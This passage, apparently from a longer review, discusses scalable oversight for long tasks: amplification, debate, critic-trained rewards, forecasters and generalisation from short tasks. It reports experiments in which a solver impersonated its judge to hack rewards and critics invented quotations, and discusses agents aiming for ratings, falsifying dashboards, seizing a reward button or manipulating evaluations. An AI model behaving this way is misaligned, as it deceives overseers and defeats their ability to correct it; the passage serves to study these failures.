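The participant had found two conflicting figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. One experiment probably measured something different, how fast the chemicals leave the gap between cells. An evaluator can test this explanation once an assistant suggests it, but has no sign that it is missing if the assistant doesn't.

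### One person with many copies of a model

Christiano proposed a related method in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's search calls its network many times to find a better move than the network's first guess, and the network then learns to guess that move directly. Christiano wanted to replace the search with a procedure that also works outside games. In his procedure, a person breaks a question into parts, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

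For example, a model may be unable to determine whether a town should build a bridge. But it may be able to estimate how many people use the ferry, what similar bridges cost and how often the river floods. A person can use those estimates to reach a better answer than the model could produce alone.

In iterated amplification, as OpenAI describes it, people then break slightly larger tasks into pieces the model has already learned to solve. The solutions become training examples for the larger tasks. The model can therefore learn tasks that had no direct training signal at the start. AlphaGo Zero always had such a signal, because every game ended in a win or a loss.

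A reader of Christiano's post thought it important that AlphaGo Zero learns from the results of games, while breaking questions into parts provides no equivalent check. Even a simulated game between two players who move at random has a winner, and these results keep the network's estimates tied to reality. Another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and probably more stable. If every copy of a model has the same false belief about how often a river floods, their combined answer will contain the same error, and further rounds of training will not reveal it.

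### Debate and the single line of play

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may know less than either. The judge can still decide because the debaters narrow the dispute to a small point.

There are some 10^360 possible games of Go from the opening, too many to examine. But if two perfect players continue from a position, they produce a single game, and anyone who can count the final score can tell who was winning. Similarly, if one debater says that a company's plan will make a profit and the other objects that the budget omits next year's wages, the first can point to the entry that includes them, and the judge has to read only that entry.

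This works only if both sides argue well. The defender of a true claim must be able to answer every objection, and the critic of a false claim must be able to find an objection that its defender can't answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the formal result. With optimal play, debate lets a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations answer any question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They can be written in this form:

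∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

In a game, the question is whether there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a further move x₃, and so on, that makes the winning condition φ true. One debater chooses x₁ and x₃, and the other chooses x₂. The judge only has to check whether φ is true for the moves they chose. In Go, that means counting the score. In other debates, the judge may be unable to check even the last claim.

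### Training an agent against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a way of producing rewards. A language model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic and argue that a solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

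Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such text. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable much longer, and the solver stayed near its highest accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
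|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points. On a task with no known answers, developers can't see accuracy start to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Adding a critic also made a new kind of reward hacking possible. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers stopped this by allowing at most 150 words per objection, although a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

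Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge, a weaker model, of the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly because the judge was hard to persuade, though the critic model easily learned to recognise correct solutions when it acted as the judge itself.

### When a critic helps the judge

A critic adds little if the judge is just as good at finding errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and defended a solution, and the weaker one judged it with or without a critic. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

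| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges in those pairs also checked the work much less often when there was a critic, and treated its opinion as evidence. In the other three pairs, the critic mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions.

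In Elasky and colleagues' results, a single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In theory, those rounds narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, so the results support getting a second opinion more than they support debate. However, Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from the extra round.

Human judges also benefit from debate but still make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, before and after reading a debate. The ten topics included mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

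Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance. In the earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it slightly.

Even after a debate, judges were right 57.6 percent of the time, so they would reward the wrong answer in more than two cases out of five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Developers could also use only the judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were right 75 percent of the time but made up only 28 percent of the total.

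Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. In the COVID-19 study, however, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. A developer would need to test each AI judge before relying on it.

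### Arguing about an effect nobody has seen

Mathematics problems and historical claims already have answers. The effect of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem is harder to debate because the facts that would settle it may not exist yet.

Suppose a laboratory wants to release mosquitoes carrying a gene that makes their female offspring infertile, and an AI system predicts that local birds will be unharmed. A critic might point out that the prediction relies on a survey that covered only spring, when the birds eat caterpillars, and a judge can check that. But if nobody has recorded what the birds eat in August, neither debater can settle the question by argument, whereas in Go they could follow a line of play to its final score.

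Both debaters may also overlook the same effect. If nobody knew that the mosquitoes pollinated a certain plant, neither debater would mention it, and Litvak's reviewers were worst at noticing what was missing.

AI assistance can still shorten the wait by identifying the observation that matters most. Biologists could then study the birds for one summer or test the mosquitoes in a large enclosure. To find harmful effects that nobody suspects, they would have to start with a release they could contain or reverse, and watch what happens.

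According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), research on making advanced AI safe includes tasks of this kind. People can't safely put an AI system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of its honesty, and judge how relevant that evidence is. The paper describes human judgement on these tasks as systematically flawed. An assistant trained to agree with that judgement would probably learn the same flaws.

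### Training a forecaster on past questions

Developers could instead train a model to predict consequences and use its predictions as rewards. They can train this model without waiting for results by using questions whose answers are already known. For example, the model might read only documents published before March and estimate the chance that a law would pass by June. The developers already know whether the law passed, so they can score the estimate immediately.

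A common penalty is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is:

q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by giving the true probability. If an event has a 70 percent chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70 percent and 0.25 for an overconfident forecast of 90 percent.

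This training works only if the model can't find the answer in the text it has seen. If its earlier training text covered the law, or if one of the March documents was updated in July, the model may learn to look for clues instead of forecasting.

A good forecaster could score an agent's action by how much it changes the predicted chance of success. AlphaGo's value network played a similar role in Go by estimating the chance of winning before the game ended. The forecaster would learn from past questions whose answers are known, as the value network learned from finished games.

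The forecaster would not need long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith points out in the same discussion that a system could spend five minutes assessing a long-term plan in exchange for a piece of candy. Its task would be short even if the plan took years to carry out.

### Can it forecast the results of an agent's own plan?

A forecaster's success on questions about past news is weak evidence that it can choose well between an agent's possible plans. A plan's results may take years to appear, but developers can quickly check only forecasts about the past or near future.

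Choosing between plans may also require finer distinctions. Suppose an event has a 52 percent chance, and one forecaster says 52 percent while another says 51. The second forecaster's average penalty is larger by 0.01², or 0.0001. Showing this difference reliably would take about 78,000 questions, by the formula used earlier for Go moves. A forecaster can therefore do well on thousands of questions without being able to tell which of two similar plans is better.

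A forecaster trained on past events may also mistake association for cause, as with refunds for angry customers. If the companies that hire turnaround consultants are already in trouble, the forecaster may predict that a healthy company would go bankrupt because its agent hired them.

If the plan is new, there may be no similar past cases to learn from. Developers also never see the results of plans that the agent rejects, so they can't check the forecasts for those plans.

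The largest difference is that an agent trained on a forecaster's scores will search for plans the forecaster overrates. Ordinary forecasting questions don't test this weakness, because events in the news do not happen because a forecaster thought them likely. As with moves in Go, the more plans the agent considers, the more the forecaster will tend to overrate the plan it scores highest. Developers could correct these errors by carrying out some of the plans and retraining the forecaster on the results, but they would have to wait for those results.

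Farquhar and colleagues warned that even an accurate forecaster may predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating. Developers would need to ask the forecaster what will really happen, and have some way to find out later. If they instead asked whether the company's dashboard will show a profit, they would reward an agent for falsifying it.

### What short tasks teach an agent to aim for

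The last proposal is to train agents on tasks that people can judge quickly, then rely on the agents to do well on longer tasks. For this to work, an agent needs both skill at long tasks and the right aim.

Ngo and Christiano debated this under Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, when GPT-3 was the leading large language model. Both thought skill might carry over, and they disagreed mainly about the aim. One of their examples was an agent trained to reduce reported crime. Over a year, it could do this by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

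Ngo argued that reducing reports over ten minutes and reducing them over a year are such different tasks that a narrow aim would be unlikely to carry over from one to the other. An agent that had practised thousands of different tasks would more probably learn something general, such as following instructions. Christiano replied that it might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. That aim fits the training at least as well, and it gets more reward whenever the person is fooled.

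Ngo thought an agent would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because it sees instructions in every task but may never see its rating, and because early in training it isn't capable enough to fool anyone. Christiano answered that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people evaluated them.

They also disagreed about whether slow checks could detect a bad goal. Ngo distinguished the quick ratings used in training from the much more careful evaluation of a system that people already use. Whole academic fields might spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems, and an agent that had never faced such studies in training would have had no practice at fooling the researchers.

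Christiano expected developers to search for any training method that did well on the slow checks, which would turn those checks into training signals too. He thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans. He considered the remaining gap in task length fairly small. If training already covers tasks from one second to one month long, it spans six factors of ten, and extending it to two years adds only about one more.

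Success at two years would still not show what the agent was aiming for. An agent that wants to help and one that wants high ratings would both do well on every check that people could run. Christiano therefore thought that developers could not discover by trial and error which training methods produced an agent that wants to help.

### Did the instruction or the reward win?

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment offers some evidence on this dispute. They instructed one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but rewarded it for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. They instructed another version to make the strongest case it could against each solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way, rarely conceding and often quibbling about the wording of a problem.

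The solver trained without a critic provides similar evidence. The researchers asked it to solve mathematics problems, but it learned to impersonate its judge. Ngo had hoped that an agent would learn to follow instructions before it learned much about its evaluator, but this solver was exploiting its evaluator less than a third of the way through training.

These results support Christiano's view that a reward can override an instruction. This can also be helpful. When the researchers told a solver to give wrong answers, training taught it to solve the problems correctly instead. But the critic's instruction and reward conflicted every time it met a correct solution. Ngo's argument may still hold when such conflicts are rare. The tasks were single mathematics problems, so the experiment did not test whether either aim carries over to longer work.

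Training with an AI judge also produced a smaller gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new problems of the same length than training with correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues can't yet explain why. The result suggests that how well an agent's learning carries over to new problems can depend on the source of its reward, even when the tasks are the same.

### Learning by waiting for failures

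Carlsmith argues that long tasks are hard to train on because results are few and take a long time to arrive. Byrnes replies that developers may not need to train on them, because most bad work becomes obvious if people wait. For example, a company that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. Byrnes considers bridges an exception, because a design flaw may stay hidden for years and then kill people.

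Byrnes also pointed out that people reached the moon without having trained on moon landings. He imagined giving an AI system a bank account containing $100,000 and promising to press a reward button if he could later withdraw $1 billion from it. He would wait a year after the withdrawal to press the button, so that lawyers, accountants and the police had time to uncover any fraud. If the system could make long-term plans and its goal was to get the button pressed, he would not need to understand its business decisions.

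This is a good argument that an owner can benefit from a long task without judging each step. But it starts with an AI system that already has the necessary skill, so it leaves open how training would produce that skill. The moon landing also depended on many shorter tests. NASA astronauts flew the lunar lander in Earth orbit and then in lunar orbit before anyone tried to land it on the moon.

The button also doesn't produce the right aim, because the AI system in this example seeks the reward and would have a reason to steal the button if it could. Byrnes expects such arrangements to be profitable "right up until catastrophe". Waiting for failures works as long as people can still correct the system afterwards. Carlsmith's summary of Byrnes's position includes the same limit, since nobody can penalise an AI system for taking control once it has done so.

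### Testing whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can partly test whether a model trained on short tasks will do well on longer ones before they rely on it. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Developers train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on the third. For long tasks, they could train an agent on work that takes an hour and test it on work that takes a day before trusting it with a week's work.

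One participant objected that the test may not distinguish good work from work that looks good to people. A model that aims to impress people has to give good answers at the first two levels, where people recognise bad ones, but at the third level it can impress them with bad answers. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the test fails if a model deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it will behave.

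A more informative experiment would hide from evaluators something that the researchers can check, as Kenton and colleagues did with the correct answers. For example, evaluators could rate an agent's work after an hour, and training would use only those ratings. The researchers would check the same work a week later. If the ratings rose while the later results got worse, the agent would be learning to impress its evaluators.

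Such an experiment would test what an agent aims for as well as its skill. METR's time horizons measure finished models. They show that agents can now complete much longer tasks than before, but not how much of that skill came from training on shorter tasks, or what an agent would do if it could earn a high rating without doing the work.
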